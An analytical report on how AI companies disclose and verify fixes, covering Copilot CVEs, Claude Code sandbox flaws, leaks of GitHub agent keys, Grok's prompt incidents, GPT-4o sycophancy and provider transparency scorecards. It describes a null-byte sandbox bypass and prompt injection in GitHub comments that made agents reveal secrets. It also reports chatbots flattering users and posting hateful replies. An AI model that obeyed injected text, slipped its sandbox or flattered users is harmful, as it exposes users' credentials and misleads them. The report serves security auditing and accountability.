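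Much of the wording is standard. GCVE (2026) lists another Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-42827, published on 22 May 2026, whose title and one-sentence description match SearchLeak's word for word. Readers can't tell from the descriptions how the two flaws differ, or whether the June fix completed one that Microsoft began in May. The explanation of why customers don't need to act is also identical for SearchLeak and EchoLeak (exploitDog, *CVE-2025-32711*, 2025).

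Even specialists can make mistakes with so little information. The US National Vulnerability Database, which assigns its own scores, gave both EchoLeak and SearchLeak a 7.5, with identical ratings on every component. Microsoft had scored them 9.3 and 6.5. The database rated SearchLeak as requiring no action from the victim, but Varonis's attack required a click, which Microsoft's score reflects. The database's analysts added their SearchLeak score a week before Varonis published its report.

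A CVE does give a flaw a shared name. Searching for CVE-2026-42824 leads to Microsoft's advisory, and from there to the press coverage and Varonis' report, which has nearly all the useful detail. Nobody can look up the audit-log flaw this way. The closest equivalent is an entry in the OECD's incident database, *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files*, which collects press reports under an AI-generated summary.

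Of the three fixes, the one without a CVE is the easiest to test. A customer can ask Copilot for a summary without a link, wait for the log to update, and check for an entry. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, ran a similar test on Microsoft's tool for building custom assistants. In September 2025 her company, Datadog, reported that four kinds of administrative change left no entry in the log, including removing an assistant's login requirement. Microsoft rated the gap "important" and fixed it, and Datadog confirmed in October that all four were being logged.

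In November Datadog tested again, and two of the four were missing. Microsoft planned another fix for January 2026, after which one of the two sometimes appeared. On 2 March Microsoft replied that its engineers could not reproduce the problem.

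## Claude Code and coding agents on GitHub: fixes shipped without advisories

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a program that reads and edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Its language model runs on Anthropic's servers, but people install the program itself in numbered versions, so outsiders can compare a fixed version with the one before it.

In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic fixed two flaws in the part of Claude Code that limits its internet access. It published a CVE for only one, under the name of a component few users have heard of. Unlike Copilot customers, Claude Code users were safe from these flaws only after installing the new version.

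### Two holes in the network sandbox

A coding agent reads a lot of text written by strangers, such as documentation and bug reports, and any of it may contain a prompt injection. Claude Code's sandbox is meant to limit the damage by restricting the agent's commands to the files and internet addresses that the user allows. Anthropic explains that without the network restrictions, a hijacked agent could send out files such as SSH keys, which developers use to log in to servers. The commands' internet traffic passes through a proxy, a small program on the user's machine that blocks requests to any address not on the user's list.

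One flaw made Claude Code allow every connection when the allowlist was empty, which is how a user would try to block all internet access. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, the sandbox became generally available on 20 October 2025 and Anthropic fixed this flaw on 26 November. In the release notes, Anthropic described a fix to "proxy DNS resolution" and did not mention security.

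The other flaw was in how the proxy compared names. If a user had allowed every address ending in google.com, an attacker could request a name consisting of the attacker's own address, an invisible character called a null byte, and then google.com. The proxy checked the ending and approved the request, but the operating system treats a null byte as the end of the text, so it connected to the attacker's address. This worked only against users who had allowed every address with a given ending, and the attacker first had to get commands running inside the sandbox, for instance by prompt injection.

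### Which version fixed the hostname flaw

The security researcher Aonan Guan reported the hostname flaw to Anthropic on 3 April 2026 and published his findings on 20 May. He says every release from October until version 2.1.90 was vulnerable, and he criticises Anthropic for issuing no CVE and leaving the flaw out of its release notes. Anthropic had closed Guan's report as a duplicate, and it told SecurityWeek that its own team had already found and fixed the flaw. It said the fix was in a public commit (a recorded change to the code) on 27 March and shipped in version 2.1.88 on 31 March. The commit was to sandbox-runtime, the open-source library that Claude Code uses for its sandbox.

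Outsiders can check much of this. *Claude Code Sandbox Bypass, When Agent Egress Becomes the Exfil Path*, from Penligent, a company that sells AI tools for security testing, confirms that the commit message describes the null-byte trick. *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* (2026) takes its release times from npm, the public registry that distributes Claude Code. Version 2.1.88 came out late on 30 March (UTC), 2.1.89 about 25 hours later, and 2.1.90 on 1 April. Guan and Anthropic disagree about which of two releases, two days apart, contained the fix, but all three versions came out before Guan's report.

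Anthropic withdrew version 2.1.88 because of an unrelated mistake, so testers can no longer simply install it and try the attack. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the package included a file from which anyone could reconstruct more than 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source. *Inside Claude Code* dates the release to 30 March and says that Anthropic promptly removed it. Copies of the source still circulate, but criminals have added malware to some of them, and a copy of uncertain origin is poor evidence anyway. Someone who saved the original package could probably prove it was genuine, since npm normally publishes a checksum for each version and the entry for 2.1.88 is still there.

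Version 2.1.89 would be the easiest to test. If it blocks the attack, Guan's version number is wrong. If the attack works, Anthropic's account becomes much less likely, though both could still be right if Anthropic accidentally dropped the fix in the rush to replace 2.1.88. Neither SecurityWeek nor Penligent reports such a test, and the first fixed version remains unknown.

More usefully, the public code shows how much the fix covers. Penligent found that, besides null bytes, the new code rejects line breaks and percent signs in names, and converts different spellings of the same numeric address into one standard form before checking it. An outsider can read the code and judge whether obvious variants of the attack would still work.

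The commit also weakens any argument that silence protected users. Attackers who follow the repository could read about the flaw three days before Anthropic released a version with the fix, but most Claude Code users don't read a library's commits.

### A CVE under another name

Anthropic published a CVE for the empty-list flaw, but it covers only the sandbox-runtime library, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025). GitLab's entry recommends upgrading the library to version 0.0.16 and does not mention Claude Code. Guan says Anthropic refused a separate CVE for Claude Code because the root cause was in the library.

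That makes sense for developers who use the library in their own software, but it creates a problem for Claude Code users. Security scanners match CVEs to software by name, so a scanner that looks up Claude Code would not find this CVE. A scanner that lists every component on the machine might also miss it. In April 2026, Anthropic shipped Claude Code's main program as a single file of about 13 megabytes, with its JavaScript components packed inside. If the November releases were built the same way, sandbox-runtime would not have appeared as a separate package.

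Users also needed to know they had been exposed. A team that had switched off internet access in October had, in Guan's words, "no way to know the sandbox was effectively off". If notified, the team could have searched its network logs for that period and replaced any keys the agent could read.

Even a team that found the CVE might have ignored it, because GitLab scores its severity at 2.3 out of 10 and GitHub's advisory scores it at 1.8. GitLab's score is based on an attacker who already has high privileges on the machine, but with a coding agent, a hidden instruction in a file may be enough to run commands.

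Anthropic does issue CVEs for Claude Code itself. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25723* (2026) describes a flaw, scored 8.8, that let commands write files outside the project. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.0.55, which also fixed the empty-list flaw, and published the CVE ten weeks later, on 6 February 2026. Scanners could then flag every older version of Claude Code. Users who updated in response also got rid of the empty-list flaw, probably without learning they had it.

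On the same day, Anthropic published a CVE for another flaw in Claude Code's sandbox. According to the vulnerability database OSV (2026), code inside the sandbox could plant commands that ran outside it when Claude Code restarted. Penligent lists two more CVEs for Claude Code, both for flaws that a malicious project could exploit before the user agreed to trust it.

Anthropic has a working process for telling Claude Code users about flaws, including sandbox flaws, but it has not explained why it didn't use that process for the hostname flaw. In July 2026, the only advisory listed for the library was still GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, which covers the empty-list flaw. The closest thing to an official notice about the hostname flaw was *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026), which Thailand's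 computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT, issued a day after Guan published.

### Users who stay on old versions

Claude Code normally updates itself, so most users probably received both fixes within days. CyberScoop's *AI's constant patching treadmill can be a security problem* (2026) explains why others don't. Some companies test every release before they allow it, and some regulated or isolated systems stay on one version. Other developers install updates by hand or keep one session open for a long time. Many wait a week or more because new releases often have bugs.

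CyberScoop reported that researchers at Backslash Security read the update log for every Claude Code release from April to early June 2026. They found more than 30 security fixes that Anthropic had not publicised and traced each one to a version and date. With one flaw, a command to delete a whole codebase could get past Claude Code's safeguards if it contained an extra backslash. Another flaw leaked users' login credentials.

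These fixes aren't silent updates under Abraham and Bucknall's definition, since Anthropic listed them under named versions. Backslash says that Anthropic tends to "patch fast and document more than anyone". But a company that updates only for security reasons would have to read the release notes for every version, as Backslash did, and Anthropic released 16 versions in the first half of June. The company would still have missed the hostname flaw, which, according to Guan, was not in the notes.

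Delaying an update can also be safer. On 31 March, attackers put malware into Axios, a component that Claude Code used, and anyone who installed or updated Claude Code through npm during a window of about three hours may have received it. The Hacker News told affected users to downgrade to a safe version. Users who did so by installing an older Claude Code also reintroduced the hostname flaw, and no advisory warned them. On 5 April, npm's "stable" label still pointed to version 2.1.85, which was vulnerable according to both Anthropic and Guan.

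### Three agents that gave away keys on GitHub

GitHub is a website where developers store code and discuss changes to it. A project can set up a workflow that starts automatically when someone proposes a change or reports a bug, and some workflows start an AI agent. The agent reads what a stranger has written, often while it has access to the project's secret keys.

Guan found that he could use this to steal the keys, and worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to try the attack on other companies' agents. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes how instructions in titles and comments made agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub reveal keys. The agents put the keys on GitHub, where the attacker could read them. Blocking unapproved websites would not have helped, because the agents need access to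 GitHub to work.

The attack does not work on every project. By default, GitHub withholds keys from workflows that start when outsiders propose changes from their own copy of a project, though some projects override this. For the attack on Copilot, a project member also had to assign the attacker's bug report to the agent. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a copy of Guan's own post, describes both limits. The table draws on that post, SecurityWeek and The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

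| | Anthropic: Claude Code Security Review | Google: Gemini CLI Action | GitHub: Copilot Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |
| Reply | Critical, 9.4 out of 10, but the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" | Accepted the report | At first a "known issue" it could not reproduce; later an "architectural limitation" |
| Change | Blocked one command and added security advice to the documentation | Added warnings to the system prompt | Said it was looking for ways to restrict access to the keys |
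| CVE or advisory by April 2026 | None | None | None |

Anthropic gave this flaw a severity score of 9.4 and published no CVE, but it published one for the empty-list flaw, which scored about 2, so severity evidently did not decide which flaws got a CVE. Anthropic's reply suggests a different reason, which is that the tool was never meant to handle hostile text, so a project that exposes it to strangers is misusing it and the documentation should say so. But the tool exists to review proposed changes, and on public projects many of those come from strangers. New users may see the added advice, but people who set up the tool before Anthropic added it have little reason to read the documentation again.

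The Next Web partly defends all three companies. There is no established way to disclose flaws of this kind, and the available remedies are incomplete. A CVE that named a fixed version could give users false confidence. An advisory could avoid that by telling users that no version is safe when reading text from strangers and that they should remove the agent's keys.

Shipping a fix without an advisory hurts users of old versions the most. Security-minded projects often set their workflows to run an exact version of a tool so that nobody can slip them a tampered update. Those projects keep running the vulnerable version until someone changes the setting, and without a CVE their scanners don't flag it.

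Anthropic's fix, made in a public commit, is narrow. It blocks ps, a command that lists running programs and can reveal their keys, but leaves the agent's other commands available. Guan points out that another ordinary command gives the same information, and argues that Anthropic should have allowed only the tools a reviewer needs. He based this criticism on reading the code and did not try a full attack after the fix. His criticism is still convincing, because the agent reads hostile text while it has access to the keys. Google's fix has a similar weakness. According to Guan, Gemini's agent kept all its tools, so the fix depends on the model following the new warnings.

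Shipped code also helped Guan after GitHub closed his report. He took apart the Copilot program and found a filter designed to keep keys from the agent's commands. The filter showed that GitHub had meant to prevent what he had done, and GitHub reopened the report and paid him.

### Old program, current model

Comparing versions works best when the language model isn't involved. To test the hostname flaw, a researcher can run the sandbox library with a small program of her own in place of Claude. Because she controls everything else in the test, the library is responsible if one version allows the forbidden connection and the next blocks it.

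The GitHub attack is harder to test this way. Suppose she installs last year's version of Anthropic's review tool and the attack fails. The tool sends its requests to a model on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic may have since retrained that model or added a filter. Either change could block the attack even if the old program is still vulnerable. She has better evidence if the attack works on the old version and fails on the new one, provided she runs both many times on the same day with the same model. Even then, her results cover only the model and filters Anthropic was running that day.

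The installed program is also hard to read, because Anthropic compresses the code before release. When version 2.1.88 exposed the readable source, people found features that Anthropic had not announced, including one that adds fake tools to requests in order to spoil the data of competitors who copy Claude's output. The security company Straiker warned that attackers could use the source to design injections that persist after Claude Code condenses a long session.

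In May 2026 Anthropic published an overview of its sandboxes that described risks the company had missed, including a way to leak data through its own file service (Willison, 2026). If Anthropic fixes such a leak by changing what the service accepts, the program on the user's machine stays the same, so comparing versions of that program will not reveal the fix.

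## Grok and GPT-4o: what published prompts and company explanations reveal about a fix

When a company publishes a chatbot's system prompt, outsiders can read at least that part of the chatbot before and after a server-side fix. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began publishing the prompts of its chatbot Grok in May 2025. Two months later, Grok praised Hitler on X, Musk's social network. OpenAI had already withdrawn a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025 because it flattered users. Both companies later explained what had gone wrong in far more detail than OpenAI gave about ShadowLeak.

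### The unauthorised change in May

On 14 May 2025 someone changed the instructions of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X, and the bot kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, gives the time of the change as about 3:15 AM PST, but California was on daylight time, so the hour may be off by one. xAI wrote that the incident happened "yesterday", which dates the statement to 15 May. The Decoder (2025) dates the statement to 16 May, probably because of time zones.

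xAI said the change broke its policies and promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, where the public could review every later change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever made the edit had got around xAI's review process. xAI promised stricter checks and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. It had also blamed an unauthorised edit in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

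Outsiders could check very little of the May fix. They could see that the behavior had stopped and could soon read a prompt without the offending instruction, but xAI had published no earlier version for comparison. They had to trust xAI about who made the edit and whether the new review process worked. Grok also questioned the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was responsible. With the 14 May prompt, outsiders could at least have looked for an instruction that explained Grok's Holocaust answers.

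### The edit people saw in July and the code they didn't

xAI added new lines to Grok's public prompt at 7:01 PM Eastern time on Sunday 6 July 2025, including an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, a copy of a report by The Verge. Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that the change came on Monday, but Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, places it on the holiday weekend, as The Verge does.

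On Tuesday 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". The new lines in the prompt seemed the obvious cause, and NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced the behaviour to the weekend update. The Decoder reports that xAI then removed the "politically incorrect" permission from Grok 3's prompt. Someone following the public prompts would have thought they had seen both the cause and the fix.

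xAI gave a different explanation late on Friday 11 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, some 31 hours after the visible edit, an update to code that runs before the model had brought old, discarded instructions back into use. The update was live for 16 hours. That would end at about 3 PM on 8 July, which fits NPR's report that Grok stopped giving text replies that afternoon.

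xAI said it had found the cause through ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time to see whether the behaviour changes. It blamed three lines. One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a thread full of hateful posts, xAI said, Grok followed these lines by joining in.

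Willison reported in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI's account could still be true, because the company may have dropped the line before it began publishing in May, and its code could have added the line back without changing the public files. In that case, the bot was following instructions that were missing from the public collection. Willison also noted that xAI updated the collection by hand, and recommended that it publish prompts automatically when it deployed them.

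Some indirect evidence supports xAI's account. The permission that observers had blamed was in Grok 4's published prompt, and MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reported that it was still there after further edits in mid-July. xAI evidently did not think the line was dangerous, but it could have been wrong, and it published no results from its experiments.

xAI's claim that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model", quoted by Wccftech, is less convincing. An instruction to match someone's tone isn't an instruction to praise Hitler. The model still had to go along with the thread, and Musk said on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". If xAI removed the three lines and left the model alone, other instructions of the same kind might produce similar posts.

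The fix may have had several parts. xAI said it had removed the old code, "refactored the entire system" and published the new prompt. During the incident, Grok's official account had also announced action to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which sounds like an output filter. Outsiders could read the prompt and test the bot with provocative posts, but they could not inspect the code changes or any filter.

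In March 2026, X was again investigating racist posts that Grok had written in response to users' prompts, according to the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). Without knowing which model and instructions were running, outsiders can't tell whether the July weakness survived or this was a new weakness.

A smaller fix that same July was much easier to check. Willison (2025) recorded that on 15 July xAI acknowledged two problems with Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme, and when they asked for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said. xAI changed the prompt and published the edit on GitHub, so anyone could read the new instruction to rely on "independent analysis, not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI" and then ask Grok the same questions again.

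Even so, the earlier prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk, so nobody could have predicted the Musk searches by reading it. The Decoder reported Willison's explanation that Grok "knows" xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI. If he is right, the tendency comes from the model, and the new line only instructs the model not to act on it.

Dated prompts also make larger tests possible. The New York Times asked Grok political questions as its prompts changed. The Decoder reports that by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, though Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. A test like this can connect a change in behaviour to a particular edit if xAI changed nothing else between the dates compared.

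### GPT-4o: a quick prompt edit, then a rollback

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

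A user who tested ChatGPT on Saturday, early on Monday and on Wednesday would have used three different systems: the new model, the new model with an emergency prompt, and the old model. If she noticed less flattery as Monday went on, she couldn't have known whether the prompt or the rollback had caused it.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, announced the rollback but did not mention Sunday's prompt edit. VentureBeat (2025) dates the statement to the night of 29 April. OpenAI described the edit in a longer account on 2 May. Willison (2025) called the first statement "relatively thin" and compared the longer one to a good postmortem of a service outage.

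A rollback is reassuring because it restores a model that people have already used, and it works even if the company has misunderstood the cause. OpenAI offered only an early assessment of the cause. During training, a model learns to produce answers that earn high scores, called reward signals. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, had together weakened the signal that limited flattery.

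Outsiders could check the rollback's effect by repeating earlier conversations, but they had no way to confirm that OpenAI had restored exactly the earlier model, because the company published no identifier matching the chatbot to a version in its developer API. OpenAI also did not say whether it had kept Sunday's prompt edit.

The account of OpenAI's testing is the most useful part for an auditor. The standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release checks included no test for flattery, and the company launched the update despite the testers' doubts. An auditor who saw only the scores would probably have approved it too. OpenAI promised to add a flattery test but published no before-and-after figures for the rollback, which makes the fix harder to judge.

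OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to announce future updates to the models in ChatGPT, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain their known limitations. Three months later it fixed ShadowLeak without telling even the researchers who had reported it. The promise covers only models, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the fix changed one, so OpenAI may not have broken it. In the same post, OpenAI says only that it will "try to communicate" changes that affect how people interact with ChatGPT. That may not cover a fix for a hidden data leak, since most users would never notice it.

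### Which prompts are public now

The table draws on the Future of Life Institute's comparison *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) and its July edition. The institute is a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The table also uses notes by Willison (2026) and SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a third-party tracking page.

| Provider | Public prompts | History |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude's chat service | Dated texts going back to July 2024 |
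| xAI | As of November 2025: Grok 4, Grok 3, Grok Explain, the bot on X, and text added to developers' requests | Edit-by-edit record since May 2025, apparently with no edits after late 2025 |
| OpenAI | Base instructions for its coding agent, Codex | A version for GPT-5.5, noted in April 2026 |
| Google DeepMind and Meta | None for their leading systems, as of November 2025 | None |
| Zhipu AI | None for its own hosted service, as of July 2025 | None |

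In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes its chat service's prompts. That seems to overlook xAI, which has also published prompts, unless he had stopped counting it. At the end of May SourcePulse listed xAI's prompt collection as inactive, with its last edit six months earlier. If that is right, an auditor looking into the racist posts of March 2026 had no current Grok prompt to read.

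Anthropic's page gives the full text of each model's prompt but doesn't compare them. Willison had Claude Code turn the page into a change history, so readers can see, for instance, how the prompt changed from Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to Opus 4.7 in April.

xAI has also used publication as a response to a different sort of failure. In July 2026 users discovered that its coding agent could upload whole folders from their computers, including login keys and password databases. xAI disabled the feature and released the program's code within hours, as Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, describes. Outsiders can inspect that code for themselves, but they have to trust Musk's promise to delete the files that xAI had already received.

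### Official and leaked copies

For most assistants, the only prompts that outsiders can read are leaked ones, which enthusiasts collect and post online. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) covers 407 prompt files from 62 companies, gathered from four such collections in June and July 2026. Allowing for near-duplicates, there were 370 distinct documents. Only 31 of the files were official, all from Anthropic.

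The researchers counted the words added and removed between successive versions of the prompts. In Anthropic's official prompts, an average release changed 1,319 words for Sonnet models and 1,424 for Opus. In a series of leaked Claude prompts covering a similar period, the average was 15,049. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, by the study's counts, the official prompt grew by 859 words and the leaked one by 6,987.

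Patsakis and colleagues conclude that series of leaked prompts mostly show how unstable the leaked record is, and they warn against reading them as a history of what companies changed. The warning is sound, but the official series is also incomplete. The researchers matched five official Claude prompts with leaked copies for the same models. The official texts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215, and most of the extra material was about tools. More than 10,000 of the words added in the leaked Opus 4.7 prompt also concerned tools. Some of those additions may have been real changes that the official version left out, so neither series shows how much Anthropic rewrote the whole prompt.

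The material missing from the official prompts matters for security because an auditor who read only those prompts could miss a rule about which web addresses an assistant may open, or when it may send an email. Such a rule would probably be in the tool instructions, which made up 57% of the leaked copies. Safety rules made up only 9% of the leaked copies, compared with about a third of the official texts. These percentages are rough, because the program that sorted the text was right on only 35 of 48 passages in a small automated check.

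The leaked copies contained text from the official versions. In four of the five pairs, 76% to 94% of the official text's five-word sequences appeared in the leaked copy, but for Sonnet 4.6 the figure was only 38%. The researchers could not vouch for the accuracy or dates of leaked files in general.

This makes a leaked prompt weak evidence about a fix. The provider may have deleted a missing line, or the copy may be incomplete. A line that does appear may have applied only on one day, or only in conversations with certain tools switched on. Sometimes it is also unclear which product a prompt came from. Willison examined one that seemed to come from Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of Grok 4, but he could not tell whether it did or whether the model had found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt by searching. A leaked prompt can still suggest what to test.

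### An audit on users' behalf

*AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, July 2026) proposes that developers show their prompts to independent auditors in confidence before a product launches. The auditors would certify prompts that meet a common standard and explain what was wrong with the others, and the public could look up which products had passed. This would avoid the need for leaks without giving attackers the text.

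The researchers tried out the method on prompts from 88 products, using leaked and publicly disclosed copies. They judged individual instructions as protecting users or working against them, under eight headings:

- openness about being an AI
- truthfulness
- privacy
- safe use of tools
- respect for users' choices
- handling of unsafe requests
- prevention of harm
- fairness

Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the labels, six trained people screened them, and three experts made the final decisions. The experts called an instruction problematic only when all three agreed.

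The analysis produced 2,420 labels on 1,818 passages, and 74 of the labels were problematic. The abstract's figure of 3,249 instructions matches neither count. All but one of the products had at least one protective instruction, and 21 covered all eight headings. In 34 products, at least one instruction worked against users. One of these instructions was never to reveal that the assistant was an AI.

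The results depend on the accuracy of the prompt copies. The researchers found no second copy for 38 of the 88 products, and only 22 of the other 50 matched a second copy by more than 70%. Anthropic had the highest average, at 62 protective labels per product. However, an Anthropic model proposed the labels, and counting protective instructions favours companies with long prompts. Human screening reduces the risk of bias from the model but doesn't correct for prompt length.

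The July Grok failure would have been a hard case for this method. An auditor might well have objected to the line about offending people, but another line that xAI blamed, "Understand the tone, context and language of the post", looks harmless. Lin and colleagues give a similar instruction as an example of one that protects users: it tells the assistant to adapt its tone to the user's needs while staying polite and neutral. xAI says it identified the harmful lines by experiment. Auditors would have to do the same, running the prompt on the actual model with hostile posts for it to answer.

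Reviewers would also have to keep checking prompts after launch. In May 2025, someone bypassed xAI's own review and changed Grok's prompt in the middle of the night. Even an accurate certificate for the earlier prompt would not have helped anyone using Grok that morning.

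## Nine providers compared: can a safety evaluation be matched to the system being served?

A published safety test helps customers only if they are using the system that the provider tested. Abraham and Bucknall checked whether outsiders could confirm this at nine companies that offer their own models to developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They found that outsiders could not confirm it at any of the nine. The same gap affects fixes, because when a provider announces that it has retested a repaired assistant and the attack now fails, customers still need to know whether they are using the repaired version.

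*Silent Updates*, a preprint released in August 2026, compares the providers. Its Silent Updates Scorecard answers 29 questions about each provider, using public documents, terms of service and ordinary use of the API, the interface through which a developer's program sends requests to a model. The preprint also covers seven hosting services, such as Amazon's Bedrock and Together AI, which run other companies' models. One rater gave the scores, and the second author then audited the evidence, which fills more than 270 spreadsheet rows.

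### From the safety report to the API

Abraham and Bucknall use "chain of custody" to mean a checkable link between a published evaluation and the exact system that customers use. Police use the term for a record of who held a piece of evidence and when, which lets a court know it is looking at the item from the scene.

An auditor trying to match a safety evaluation to the version of GPT-5 being served would start with OpenAI's system card, a 40-page safety report that gives scores for how often several variants of the model avoid unsafe answers. In the card, OpenAI calls the tested systems gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking. These are names for model families, so OpenAI can keep using them when the underlying models change.

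She would then turn to the API, where OpenAI offers a *snapshot* called gpt-5-2025-08-07. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, and its identifier should always refer to that version. The system card does not say which snapshot OpenAI tested, so she can't tell whether the scores came from this one. She might guess that they did, because OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Even if she is right, she can't confirm that what OpenAI serves under that name has the same weights, system prompt and filters as the system it tested.

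Finally, she would look for the content policy that applied to the tested version. OpenAI has one set of usage policies for its whole service and does not tie them to particular models. Abraham and Bucknall count this as another break in the chain, but it matters little for a security fix because usage policies mostly tell customers what they may do. A provider can repair an email leak without changing them.

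Of the nine providers, Anthropic comes closest to letting outsiders match its safety evaluations to the model it serves. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, which developers can call by name. Abraham and Bucknall give Anthropic only partial credit because, for some dangerous capabilities, it reports the highest score among several internal snapshots, including some with their safeguards removed. This is a cautious way to report danger, but some of the scores may not describe the model customers use.

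Anthropic's result also depends on how strictly one reads the scorecard. In the main text, Abraham and Bucknall look for a way to verify that the served system, including its filters, is identical to the tested one. In the appendix, they require only that an outsider be able to connect the model in the API to a published evaluation using public information. Anthropic's documents for Opus 4.7 arguably meet this lower standard, but they don't meet the stricter one. An auditor judging a fix needs the stricter standard because the fix may be in a filter.

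### The main counts

| What an outsider can find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A public changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 of 9 |
| A fixed version that developers can keep using | 5 of 9 |
| Changes in the behaviour of existing models, listed by version | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Safety-relevant changes marked in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
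| Which fixed version a movable name currently refers to | 2 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot that the provider evaluated | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to confirm that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |
| The snapshot behind the provider's own chatbot | 0 of 7 |

The last count covers only the seven providers that run a chatbot. A provider got no credit for showing only a family name on the screen, such as "GPT-5" or "Claude Sonnet 4", because that name could refer to several snapshots.

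Providers do test their models, and six of the nine compare safety results from one version to the next. But they leave out the information needed to match those results to a running system.

Eight of the nine providers keep a changelog, but only two mark safety-relevant changes. Most changelog entries announce new models and prices, so a researcher whose attack has stopped working would usually find no explanation there.

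Most of the nine providers don't document behaviour changes. The exact number that do is uncertain because the paper gives it as both four of nine and 3/9 in the same sentence.

### When the name stays and the model changes

An *alias* is a stable name that a provider can point to different snapshots over time. Developers like aliases because their programs get each new model without a code change. Google, for example, offers a Gemini alias that always points to the latest stable version.

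Abraham and Bucknall's main example is deepseek-chat, a name under which DeepSeek served ten documented releases in 19 months. DeepSeek's *Change Log* also lists ten, from an upgrade on 17 May 2024 to V3.2 on 1 December 2025. In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the name to another model, V4-Flash, and announced that it would retire the name in July.

Suppose a researcher found a jailbreak through deepseek-chat on 20 September 2025 and tried it again ten days later. DeepSeek upgraded the model on 22 September and again on 29 September. It said the first upgrade addressed problems users had reported, such as answers that mixed Chinese and English, and it did not mention jailbreaks in either entry. If the attack failed on the second try, the cause could be either upgrade or a change that DeepSeek never listed.

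DeepSeek announced both upgrades with a version and a date, so neither was a silent update. It also releases model weights. If it has published the weights of the older version, the researcher can run that model on her own machine and try the jailbreak there, which she can't do with an old version of Claude or GPT-5. She still wouldn't have any filters DeepSeek ran around the model in September.

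All nine providers offer versioned model names, but a versioned name doesn't guarantee that the model stays the same either. On 10 September 2026 DeepSeek retired V4-Flash and began sending requests for deepseek-v4-flash to V4.1-Flash, a model with a new architecture. DeepSeek announced the change, which was meant to keep customers' programs working.

Anthropic's naming can also confuse people. Anthropic's *Models overview*, an older page from 2025, explains that the company typically moved its aliases to a new snapshot within a week of its release. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, names without a date have referred to specific snapshots since the Claude 4.6 generation. Thus claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, whereas claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot. An auditor who mistook the newer name for an alias would wrongly suspect that the model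 had changed.

### When the model stays and the filter changes

Even a perfect snapshot keeps only the model unchanged. Anthropic, which is unusually clear about this, promises that the weights behind a model's identifier will not change, but says that the router, the safety classifiers and the software that picks each word can. It tells customers that if a previously stable model behaves unexpectedly, a change in this surrounding infrastructure is "the most likely cause".

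If Anthropic fixed a reported jailbreak by retraining a filter, a tester who had recorded the model's identifier would see the same identifier before and after the fix. She could rule out a new model, provided Anthropic kept its promise, but she could not tell when the filter had changed or whether it had changed again the next day.

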